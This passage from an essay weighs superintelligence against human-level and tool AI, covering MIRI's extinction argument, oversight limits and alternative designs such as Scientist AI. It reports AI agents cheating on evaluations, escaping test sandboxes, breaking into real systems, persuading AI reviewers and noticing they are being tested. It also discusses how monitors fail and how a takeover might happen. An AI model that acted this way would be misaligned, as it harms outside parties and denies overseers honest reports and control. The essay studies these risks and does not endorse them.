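Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump the car across a drawbridge as it opens, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone inside. The driver at least asks the passengers first, whereas Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives new AI models might endanger.

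In medicine, patients give informed consent to the risks of their own treatment. Häggström does not think this rule can apply unchanged to a technology that affects everyone, because if everyone had a veto, nobody could build anything with wide effects. He proposes that developers should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's people, after elections in which the dangers of AI were a central issue and voters understood them.

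A majority vote to go ahead would still expose a large minority to a risk of death that they had rejected. But a vote against would also harm people, such as someone with an incurable disease who would gladly have taken the gamble. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from superintelligence arriving early than the young and comfortable. Most moral codes treat exposing someone to a new danger as worse than failing to rescue them, which favours those who refuse the risk. Even so, it would be wrong to assume that everyone has agreed to a delay.

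Even an agreed limit on risk would be hard to apply. Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI, and put his own at 2%. Häggström points out that this limit has to cover all new models together. If each release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. AI companies would therefore have to share one limit, and somebody would have to decide how much of it each company could use.

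The people now making the decision also have unusual incentives. Binder warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take more risk than is best for humanity. They would gain a long life if the gamble succeeded, and could ignore the loss of future generations if it failed. An older founder might also accept a risk that a 20-year-old would refuse.

Bostrom can reply that his analysis leaves open who should decide, just as a doctor can estimate the odds of an operation and let the patient choose. But the decision to build superintelligence would affect everyone, unlike one patient's decision to have surgery, and no institution yet exists that could ask everyone whether to go ahead.

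## Dangers that grow as AI passes human level

In their calculations, Bostrom and Jones take the chance of catastrophe as given and do not explain why it should be greater for a superintelligence than for AI about as able as a typical person. Many critics of superintelligence accept or at least tolerate human-level AI because they expect people to be able to check its work, survive its mistakes and switch it off. They doubt that people could do any of this with a system far more capable than themselves.

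### Work that people can no longer check

Developers make language models behave largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what the raters like. A model can earn a high rating by doing a task well or by only appearing to, and training rewards both equally when raters can't tell the difference. *The Problem*, an essay by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the method breaks down completely once AI works on problems that people aren't smart enough to follow. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that people would be unable to reliably supervise AI much smarter than themselves.

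People can sometimes check work that they do not understand. Lean confirmed every step of the Riemann proof, including parts outside Alpöge's expertise. But nothing like Lean exists for checking a national pension reform, whose faults might take 30 years to appear. Asking the AI is not a reliable substitute. All five leading models in a British government test reportedly cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

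Another option is to have AI check AI, since finding a flaw is often easier than avoiding one. Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous abilities, tried this when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, says the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI reviewers, which he called "very credulous". Those reviewers were similar to the models they judged. A reviewer much weaker than the system it checked would presumably be easier to fool.

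In November 2026 OpenAI conceded that even if developers build perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". The company gives this as a reason to limit how far AI surpasses people.

The concession makes sense because an AI can be aligned with people without being under their control. A six-year-old king might have a brilliant regent who wants only what is good for him, but the king cannot judge the regent's advice, so the regent rules. If the regent became slightly less devoted, the king would be unlikely to notice. People advised by a superintelligence could still refuse its advice, but they would have little basis for deciding, and each time they refused they might give up a benefit they could not assess.

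People already depend on pilots and surgeons whose work they cannot judge, but other pilots and surgeons can judge it. A superintelligence would have no human peers to check its advice. A long record of good advice would give people some reason to trust it, though mainly on decisions similar to those it had already advised on.

### Errors in an AI's goals

Developers cannot write down everything people want, so they train AI on imperfect measures of it, such as ratings and test scores. How much this matters depends partly on how hard the system searches for a high score. Suppose it considers many plans and picks the one that scores best, where

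score = true value + error

If a plan's true value and the error in its score are independent and follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the top-scoring plan's score reflects its true value. On average, the top-scoring plan of 1,000 has a true value about 2.3 standard deviations above that of a typical plan, and the top-scoring plan of a million about 3.4. A more powerful search still finds better plans, but their true value rises only about half as much as their scores.

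The result changes if the measure's errors are occasionally enormous, as when a plan exploits a loophole in it. A wide enough search will then nearly always select such a plan, and the true value of the selected plan falls back towards the average. A measure that worked well for a modest system can therefore fail for a powerful one, even though nobody has changed the measure or the system's aims.

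A plan of average value is merely disappointing. Exploiting a loophole becomes dangerous when it does damage, and a more capable system can do more damage. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. A weaker model that pursued its score just as excessively would have failed to get in, and its developers might never have noticed the problem.

### MIRI's argument

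MIRI goes much further and argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares made the same case in a 2025 book. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, a definition that does not explicitly require outperforming large groups of experts. The argument has five claims.

1. AI will not stop at human level.
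2. A superintelligence will pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would destroy humanity.
5. Governments can prevent this by halting its development.

The first claim is easier to accept than the speed MIRI predicts. MIRI expects AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to superintelligence, and notes that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to beating every human player in three days. But Go has exact rules, so the program could play unlimited practice games against itself, whereas an AI can't practise running a hospital that way. A LessWrong commenter on *the problem*, a copy of the essay, objects that MIRI's outlook relies heavily on very fast progress. The commenter argues that if people had three years to work with near-human AI before it became obviously superintelligent, it would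 be much harder to judge whether AI was likely to take over.

MIRI supports the second claim with the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them but never stops trying to win, and needs no feelings or desires to do this. MIRI reasons that long, complicated jobs in an unpredictable world require the same persistence, so developers who want AI to do such jobs will build persistent systems. Being switched off or given a new goal is an obstacle for such a system, because either would make it less likely to achieve its present goal.

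Stockfish is also a good example for the other side, because it plays relentlessly but does nothing to stop its owner from closing the program. MIRI can answer that a general system, unlike Stockfish, would know about its owner. Even so, an AI might work hard on a task without wanting to continue once people call it off. The evidence from real models is mixed. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that had accidentally made its test impossible to complete. It tried to leave the test eight times. When it could not, it looked for other ways to finish and broke into a stranger's computer, apparently believing the machine was part of the test.

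For the third claim, MIRI argues that developers grow AI instead of designing it. They choose a training method and data, which produce a network whose inner workings they mostly do not understand. Training rewards behaviour, so it can produce a system that behaves well without having the goals its developers intended. Similarly, natural selection selected humans only for passing on their genes, but they ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them do that until they invented junk food. MIRI expects an AI's goals to diverge from what its training rewarded once it becomes clever enough to find options that its training never covered.

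The comparison with evolution leaves out much of what developers can do. They can inspect a model, write new lessons for it and reject a whole design after a bad test, none of which evolution could do with brains. Models also learn from human writing, which is full of human values, so developers may not have to specify those values from scratch. MIRI replies that an AI can know what people value without caring about it, and that an AI with bad goals could behave well until it had a chance to seize power. This is possible, but it makes the third claim hard to test, because the claim is compatible with good behaviour as well as bad. Only a much better understanding of how models work could refute it.

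MIRI defends the fourth claim by arguing that a superintelligence would want energy, materials and freedom from interference for almost any purpose, even if it did not hate people. People use the first two and might interfere. Some optimists reply that it would gain more by trading with people, because even a trader who is better at everything can benefit from exchange. MIRI answers that people did not keep trading with horses after they invented the car. Another possible reply is that an AI with even slight concern for people might leave them the Earth, because it would give up little if it could reach the vastly greater resources elsewhere. This depends on some concern for people having survived training.

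Bottlenecks are a stronger objection to the fourth claim. If slow experiments and scarce equipment limit how fast a superintelligence can cure disease, they also limit how fast it can build a rival industry or develop new weapons. MIRI grants that a civilisation thinking 10,000 times as fast as ours would not invent things 10,000 times as fast, though MIRI expects a clever mind to need fewer tests. Breaking things is also usually easier than making them, so bottlenecks probably limit harm less than they limit benefits. Supporters who expect superintelligence to transform medicine and energy within a few years should also expect a badly aligned system to be able to do great harm just as quickly.

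MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively. A chain of four claims is 90% likely to hold only if each claim is about 97% likely on average, given the ones before it. None of the evidence above seems strong enough for that. If each claim were 80% likely, the chain would still be 41% likely to hold, far above the 2% that Aaronson gave as his own limit. So the argument can be a serious reason not to build such a system even if it doesn't establish MIRI's figure.

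### A failure that allows no second attempt

MIRI's pessimism depends heavily on what it calls the "first critical try". Engineers normally make new machines safe by learning from earlier failures. If each design has an independent 80% chance of being safe, and engineers can notice a failure and try again, the chance that at least one of the first three designs works is over 99%. If the first failure kills everyone, the chance of success is 80%, because nobody can try a second design.

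The usual answer is that developers will release a series of models on the way to superintelligence, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can correct faults while the faults are still small. The incidents of 2026 have led to some corrections of this kind. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people in ways that went beyond their task. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI then paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened controls on internet access and begun to monitor tests in real time.

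MIRI doubts that lessons from AIs with no chance of taking over would apply to one that could. It compares relying on them to watching a politician play a board game to learn whether they would abuse power. There must be a first system that could take over, however many weaker ones came before it.

How much that matters depends on whether AI's behaviour changes smoothly. If each model resembles the last, 50 small steps give a good deal of evidence about the 51st. A sudden change would make that record much less useful. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale. At human level, a developer who was wrong about this would probably survive to correct the mistake.

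### Power over other people

An AI that always obeyed would bring a different danger, because whoever gave it orders could use it to seize power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by the AI itself. Rulers have always needed soldiers, tax collectors and engineers, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. AI that did all their jobs would remove this check, and better alignment would increase the danger if the AI were aligned with one person.

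Greater ability also increases the value of a lead. MIRI's minimum for superintelligence is the equivalent of a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people. Whoever had such a system a month before everyone else would gain more than 800 years of thinking. With AI that ran at ten times human speed, the same lead would give ten months, which rivals might be able to make up. The time needed to build factories and run experiments would reduce the practical value of either lead.

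Nielsen warned in his earlier essay that an obedient AI could serve a dictator or a cult. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) goes further and argues that much alignment research is counterproductive, because it brings such power sooner without making it safe. RLHF turned rude and erratic chatbots into products that people wanted, and the success of ChatGPT helped start a race for superintelligence.

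His criticism is fair but incomplete, because an AI that nobody can control is no use for defence either. Nielsen accepts that control may well help, and admits he does not know what to do instead, beyond strengthening institutions and defences outside the AI companies. He also considers a historical objection to his argument. Someone in 5000 BCE who learned that individuals would one day have 1,000 times as much destructive power would have predicted ruin, yet people developed law, democracy and the separation of powers. But those took thousands of years, and Nielsen thinks it would be foolish to assume governance will now improve fast enough.

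Zuckerberg wants to avoid concentrating power by giving everyone a superintelligence, but this makes Nielsen's problem harder. If one person in a million wanted to cause a catastrophe, eight billion users would include 8,000 such people. A single careful owner could refuse to serve them, but everyone else would then depend on that owner's goodwill. Human-level AI presents the same choice between concentration and proliferation, but it gives each person who controls it less power.

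### Incidents and measurements from 2026

If danger rose steadily with capability, newer and better models should misbehave more. The events of 2026 support this only in part.

In the most serious known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into several systems over two months without anyone realising what they were doing, and finally attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack, which lasted several days, on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI described the attack as the first known case of a group of automated agents taking offensive action without permission.

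Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a wider search through about 481 million records found no other case as severe. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic also became less confident about its models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raises the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

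The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Such counts show that the problem is common across the industry, but not that it is getting worse, because companies now run far more agents and look harder for misbehaviour.

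Successive versions of Anthropic's most capable model allow a more direct comparison, and they show the opposite trend, with the more capable versions breaking out of a test environment much less often. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the environment, and the models could finish most of the tasks only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2 was also the best at finding security flaws.

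Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for security and safety, has found very large differences between developers in how often their agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures this across 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figures for some of the newest models with figures from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
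|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Capability alone cannot explain a range this wide. Some of the strongest models in the table cheat least, so the way developers train them must matter a great deal. That is encouraging for anyone who thinks safety is a matter of effort, though careful training by some developers won't be enough if the least careful one determines the risk to everybody.

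Low rates of misbehaviour are also weaker evidence when a model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks a model is 50% likely to be trustworthy, and a trustworthy model would pass the test 99% of the time. If an untrustworthy model would pass only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model is trustworthy to 83%. If an untrustworthy model can detect the test and so would pass 90% of the time, a pass raises that probability to only 52%. Help Net Security notes that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic itself says this makes behaviour outside tests harder to predict, though it does not mean that the model behaved well only because it suspected a test.

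Oversight is getting harder at the same time. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. AISI found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

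The total danger depends on how often a model misbehaves, how much harm it can do and how likely people are to miss it. The rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's test fell about 13-fold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. If real-world misbehaviour fell as much, the danger fell too, unless the other two factors together grew more than 13-fold. They probably did not grow that much in a few months. They could grow far more between today's models and a superintelligence, and no test of present models can show whether the rate of misbehaviour would fall enough to compensate.

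### Large numbers of human-level AIs

Developers would run millions of human-level systems, while people who would stop at that level tend to picture a single one that an expert could supervise. Running millions can create some of the dangers that critics associate with superintelligence. MIRI's minimum for a system that could destroy humanity is a nation of fast-thinking scientists, which is superhuman only in speed. Its members are much more capable than a typical person, but they don't need ideas beyond those a human could have.

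People can lose the ability to check AI's work when there is too much of it, even if they could understand every line. The Hugging Face attack showed this on a small scale. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, about 1,200 agents found the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Someone reading one item a minute, 40 hours a week, would need almost seven months to get through them.

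Copies of one model also share its faults. If 1% of a country's officials would support a coup, the other 99% can stop them. But if one model does every official's job, and there is a 1% chance that it would support a coup, there is a 1% chance that the whole civil service would join. Human-level AI could also help a dictator. Keeping records, watching cameras and guarding buildings take only ordinary ability, and an obedient machine police force would fire on a crowd if ordered to.

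The number of AI copies could grow very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that once AI contributes as much to research as people do, its contribution would keep growing at least 25-fold a year, even if no single AI became more skilled. This is because running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, while the available hardware grows about 2.5 times. At that rate, there would be 625 times as many AI researchers after two years. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade. If political events also sped up tenfold, the 13-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

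Stopping at human level would reduce some dangers much more than others. It would do little to prevent one person from commanding a vast workforce, and rapid change could still overwhelm governments. But with enough time and staff, people could work out what a human-level system had done and why, which might be impossible with a superintelligence. Developers would still have to pay for that work and slow their systems down to give people time to do it. METR's investigators could reconstruct much of how OpenAI's agents had planned their attack, but by then the agents had been breaking into systems for two months.

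## Ways to get the benefits without superintelligence

Several researchers and one large company think people can get most of the promised benefits of superintelligence without building a general system that surpasses everyone and acts on its own. Their designs let AI be superhuman in some respects and restrict it in others. Another option is to stop pushing for greater capability and make better use of existing AI.

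### Limits on autonomy, generality and intelligence

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) separates three properties that people often conflate when discussing AI. Autonomy is how independently a system acts, generality is how many kinds of task it can handle, and intelligence is how well it does them. Aguirre thinks the worst dangers come from systems that are strong in all three, because they could replace people on a large scale and escape their control. He reserves the term AGI for systems that match or exceed the best humans in all three, a much higher bar than matching a typical person. He calls the safer alternatives "tool AI".

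| Strong in | Example | Aguirre's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A program that bids in auctions | Among the easiest to control |
| Generality | A small language model | Among the easiest to control |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo | Among the easiest to control |
| Autonomy and generality | A personal assistant of limited ability | Useful, but needs careful management |
| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car | Useful, but needs careful management |
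| Generality and intelligence | A system that answers hard questions but cannot act | Useful, but needs careful management |
| All three | AGI in Aguirre's sense | Nobody should build it yet |

Developers could also combine several tools into a larger system, as long as people could follow what the parts were doing and none of them came close to AGI. Or they could spend half of a computing budget on a general model and the other half on training it further in one field. That model would be superhuman in that field and near human level elsewhere.

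Aguirre wants any system that acts by itself to come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide for other machines on which lives depend. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down. Today programmers can prove only simple properties of fairly short programs, though AI that writes proofs should make it possible to prove more complex properties of longer ones.

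He argues that people would lose "surprisingly little" by stopping there. The world already has nuclear physicists and biologists, and good tools would help them work much faster. He grants that cures for all diseases would take longer, and considers this a real drawback. But he thinks people can wait until a more powerful system is safe, and that almost everyone will still enjoy the rewards. This leaves out the people who would die during the wait, whose interests are the main moral argument for moving quickly.

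Limits on autonomy also slow everyday work. If an AI needs one second for each of a job's 100 steps, it can finish in under two minutes without supervision. If a person takes a minute to approve each step, the job takes about an hour and 42 minutes. Asking for approval only at the risky steps would avoid most of that delay, but then the AI, or some other system, has to recognise which steps are risky.

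Microsoft's plan restricts generality and autonomy in a similar way. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes systems that are built for particular problems, "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited independence. Suleyman expects a series of such systems to be easier to align and contain than a single general one, and to provide almost all the same benefits. According to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025), Microsoft accepts that it may have to give up some capability to keep people in control.

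Some of Suleyman's examples don't fit his description. Medical diagnosis is a single domain, but clean energy covers several, since he hopes AI will help with batteries, power grids, carbon removal and fusion. He also promises everyone an AI companion that teaches, gives advice and gets things done. Such a companion has to be general and act on its owner's behalf, so any increase in its intelligence would bring it closer to the combination Aguirre wants to avoid. Suleyman doesn't name a level of ability at which Microsoft would stop improving it.

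### General ability divided into services

*Reframing Superintelligence*, by the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019), questions the assumption that very general ability must belong to a single agent. Drexler proposes a design called comprehensive AI services, in which each system performs a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing an aircraft part, and then stops. Together the services can cover any task, because some of them develop new services. To develop a product, one service might work out what a customer wants, while others propose designs, build and test them, and collect complaints from users.

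The finished product does not need to be able to modify itself, so engineers can test a stable version before releasing it. Better services would help develop better AI, so recursive self-improvement could still happen, but in an open development process that people direct rather than inside an agent that rewrites itself.

A system can have broad knowledge without having broad aims, and Drexler's best illustration of this is translation. A perfect translator would need a deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, yet its task would end with the last sentence of the text. Drexler adds that the harder developers push a system to translate quickly and well, the less computing power it has to spare for anything else.

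In a later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler compares the arrangement with the organisations that sent people to the Moon. Competing AI planners would propose plans for a project, and people would choose among the plans with the help of AI critics. Specialised systems would then do the work within fixed budgets, while other systems looked for problems. Safety would come from this division of roles, so people would not have to trust every part.

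Drexler expects to lose almost nothing by replacing a single agent that has lasting goals with a collection of AI services. But this design avoids superintelligence only if the word means such an agent. A capable enough collection of services would also count under Genewein and colleagues' strict definition, and Drexler himself writes of "superintelligent-level" services. If he is right, critics of superintelligence should object to how developers organise it rather than to its capability.

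The incidents of 2026 count against the hope that bounded tasks are enough. The evaluation given to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face was a bounded task, yet hundreds of them worked together to cheat on it. Drexler could reply that his design would have prevented this by limiting communication and using differently trained systems as critics and monitors, and he may be right. But these protections take money and effort, and a company can use the agents without them.

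### Prediction without goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wants to build an AI system with no goals of its own. He calls it "Scientist AI", and in June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it. In Time's *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, he rejects the idea that people have to accept AI agents to get AI's benefits. He says a cure for cancer would not be worth it if another version of the same AI made bioweapons that killed billions.

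*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data. The other weighs those theories to answer questions and gives its answers as probabilities.

The system could also suggest experiments, favouring those that should reduce its uncertainty most. Suppose that two theories of a disease are equally likely. An experiment that would give the same result under both would provide no information about which is right. One that would point to the right theory 90% of the time would provide about 0.53 bits of information, where one full bit would settle the question. People would run the experiment, add the result to the data and ask again. Research would still have to wait for experiments to finish, as it would with a superintelligence.

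In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) explain how training might produce such a system. Today's models learn to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, along with the facts. Scientist AI would treat most text as a record of what somebody said. If a company claimed that its drug was safe, the system would have to estimate separately whether that was true and consider other reasons for the claim, such as the company's wish to sell the drug.

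Training would never reward the system for what happened after people acted on its answers. The system would learn from a fixed set of data, so it could not improve its score by changing the world. A separate program would handle any actions and withhold an answer if the system predicted that giving it would raise the risk of serious harm too much.

The 2026 paper's main result is an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

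chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they meet the training objective. C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because the harms they have in mind would require many false answers that fit together. They expect C to be small because nothing in the training directly rewards those answers. Both expectations are plausible, but nobody has measured either number for a working system, and the limit is of little use if either is large. The limit also does not cover mistakes due to lack of data, people who use correct answers to do harm, or agents that someone builds around the predictor.

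It is not yet clear how capable such a system would be. The paper lists requirements for a procedure that separates claims from facts, but does not supply a finished one. According to LawZero (2026), Nvidia donated computing power in July for training and testing the core components. Scientist AI would also do without a training method in which developers reward a model for any series of actions that solves a problem. Time credits this method with much of AI's recent progress in programming and scientific reasoning. On one test of real software problems, the best score rose from 2% to 71.7% during 2024. Bengio may therefore have to give up some capability as well as autonomy.

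### Wider use of existing AI

Developers could also stop near today's level of capability and let the price fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion now would cost about $1,000 in ten years. The estimate may be cautious, since the prices that companies charge for a given score on standard tests have fallen 5- to 13-fold a year since 2023. But the savings depend heavily on the rate, and if costs only halved each year, the same workload would still cost almost $1 million after ten years.

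Cheaper computing would let hospitals, schools and small firms afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for now. Genewein and colleagues describe a system in which AI agents propose new uses for existing drugs and compete to find the best. Another of their examples is more worrying: OpenAI's search for security flaws in the Linux operating system found nearly 1,000 that could give users privileges they should not have. Lower costs would help both attackers find such flaws and defenders repair them. If each side responded by using more AI and the newest models, much of the saving would disappear.

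Lower prices do not help with tasks that today's models cannot do no matter how much people spend on them. People who choose cheaper models instead of more capable ones give up any discoveries that only a more capable system could make, and they cannot know in advance how much they are giving up.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that adoption limits the benefits of AI more than capability does. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between improving AI methods, turning those methods into products, and changing how people and organisations work. The last is usually the slowest. When factory owners first adopted electricity, many just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had redesigned their buildings and their workers' jobs around many small motors.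 Narayanan and Kapoor expect the big gains from AI to take decades too, especially in fields such as medicine, where the danger of mistakes is a good reason to move slowly.

If they are right, a hospital that has not yet learned to use present AI would gain little from a superintelligence. Training staff and testing products would do more for its patients. Drexler expects faster change, with AI replacing whole processes and bypassing inflexible organisations. Adoption can be quick in software. Genewein and colleagues mention a 500,000-line program that AI helped convert to another programming language in under two weeks. A hospital cannot as easily bypass the people who license its drugs and sign its prescriptions. Slow adoption weakens the case for building a superintelligence but does not refute it, because a superintelligence might find more ways around such obstacles than present AI can.

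### Specialised systems and general models

AlphaFold is the best evidence that AI can be extremely useful while being superhuman in only one field. It only predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Aguirre notes that it used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model from 2023.

But protein structure suited a specialised system unusually well. Biologists had agreed on the question and had spent decades measuring the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins, which gave AlphaFold examples to learn from and its developers a clear way to check its answers. Researchers using AlphaFold still have to decide which protein matters in a disease and what to do about it.

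A general model could do some of that work. It might propose new proteins that attach to a target in the body, as many drugs do, while specialised models supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test.

If each protein design had an independent 10% chance of attaching to its target, a laboratory that tested 20 would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one that did. That would be a useful success rate, although the protein would still be far from a medicine.

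It would be hard to tell how much the general model had contributed. Researchers would have to give the same targets to the specialised models alone, because some targets are much harder than others. Even so, success would be better evidence that people don't need superintelligence than that they don't need general AI.

Suleyman's medical example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which correctly diagnosed 85% of a set of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors managed about 20% at most. The doctors had to work without colleagues or textbooks, so the comparison exaggerates the system's advantage over a real hospital. Suleyman presents MAI-DxO, Microsoft's most successful example of specialised AI, as a step towards domain-specific superintelligence, but it depends on general AI because it works by directing general language models through the stages of a diagnosis.

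Supporters of superintelligence can argue that the hardest problems cross too many fields for specialised systems. Aguirre concedes that even driving, which looks like a narrow task, requires wide knowledge of the world to do reliably. Ending a disease may involve genetics, chemistry, manufacturing and persuading people to accept treatment. The crucial step may be a connection between fields that nobody had thought to make, as it was in many of the mathematical proofs of October 2026.

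Drexler's translator is one reply, because it has knowledge of every field but performs only one task. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest using a general but goal-free system to train narrower ones, which would gain some of its ability but cover only the relevant science. Neither proposal requires a system that is both general and autonomous.

Both, however, depend on somebody dividing the problem into suitable tasks. Engineers can do this for a space mission because they understand broadly how the parts fit together. If nobody understands a disease well enough to divide up the work, a very capable AI would have to do it, and people would be approving a plan they could not judge.

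### How tools become agents

A passive system is easy to turn into an agent. With Scientist AI, for example, someone could write a simple program that queries it for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carries out that action, and includes the action and its result in the next query. Together, the program and the predictor would pursue the goal persistently, even though the predictor has no goals of its own.

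Aguirre acknowledges that pushing hard on any one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be difficult to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models that plan poorly or avoid questions about what to do. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He expects advanced services to make such agents easier to build, and thinks people probably will build them unless somebody actively prevents it.

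Bengio proposes using Scientist AI as a guard that would estimate the chance of harm from each action an agent wanted to take. Where a safety rule was ambiguous, it would consider several plausible interpretations and could block an action that seemed likely to violate any one of them. This would be stricter than most human supervision and would sometimes stop harmless work.

In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio says that the guard has to be at least as smart as the agent it watches. To guard a superintelligent agent, developers would therefore need a superhuman predictor. They would still be building superhuman intelligence, though some of it would have no goals. A guard also works only where people install it. A company can require one for customers who use its model over the internet, but anyone who obtains a copy of the model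 can run it without the guard.

### Rivals who reject the limits

Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may be able to improve them faster and let them operate more freely. If customers prefer an assistant that finishes a job in two minutes to one that spends nearly two hours asking for permission, a careful company will lose business and could also lose researchers and investors.

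Drexler argues that racing is a poor bet when AI could make everyone far richer. Suppose two countries each have half of the world's resources, AI could multiply the total by 1,000, and every doubling of wealth is worth the same to them. If they share the gains equally, each becomes 1,000 times richer. If one races and wins 90% of the total, it becomes 1,800 times richer, but on this scale the larger gain is worth only about 8.5% more. If the loser stayed at today's level of wealth, a country should race only if its chance of winning was above 92%, and no government could be that confident.

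The calculation leaves out the fear that a rival will race anyway, which may lead a country to prefer even a small chance of winning to being at the rival's mercy. Drexler accepts that abundance would reduce the motive for conflict but would not provide security. He proposes large-scale defences that would make attack pointless, and inspections that reveal threats while protecting other secrets. Governments would need some confidence in both before they relied on a rival's restraint.

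Bengio wants companies, governments and the staff of AI laboratories to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. Aguirre wants governments to enforce limits by law. But in the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues write that regulations and treaties can reduce but not eliminate the risk of a rogue superintelligence. They think humanity may need a safe superintelligent agent to defend itself. They would use Scientist AI to find out whether such an agent is possible, because an agent with hidden goals might propose a design that served its own ends.

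## How long AI would stay near human level

Plans to live with roughly human-level AI, or to stop development there, depend on that stage lasting. If AI went from human level to superintelligence within a year, a law written for human-level AI could be out of date before it took effect.

Genewein and colleagues find it implausible that progress would stop exactly at human level, because several separate obstacles would all have to be insurmountable at that point. They think, with low confidence, that AI is more likely to level off before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. They believe superintelligence within the next decade or two is hard to dismiss, though they don't give a probability.

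### Four routes past human level

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could pass human level. Developers can pursue all of them at once, and progress on one may help with the others.

| Route | How AI would pass human level | What could slow it |
|---|---|---|
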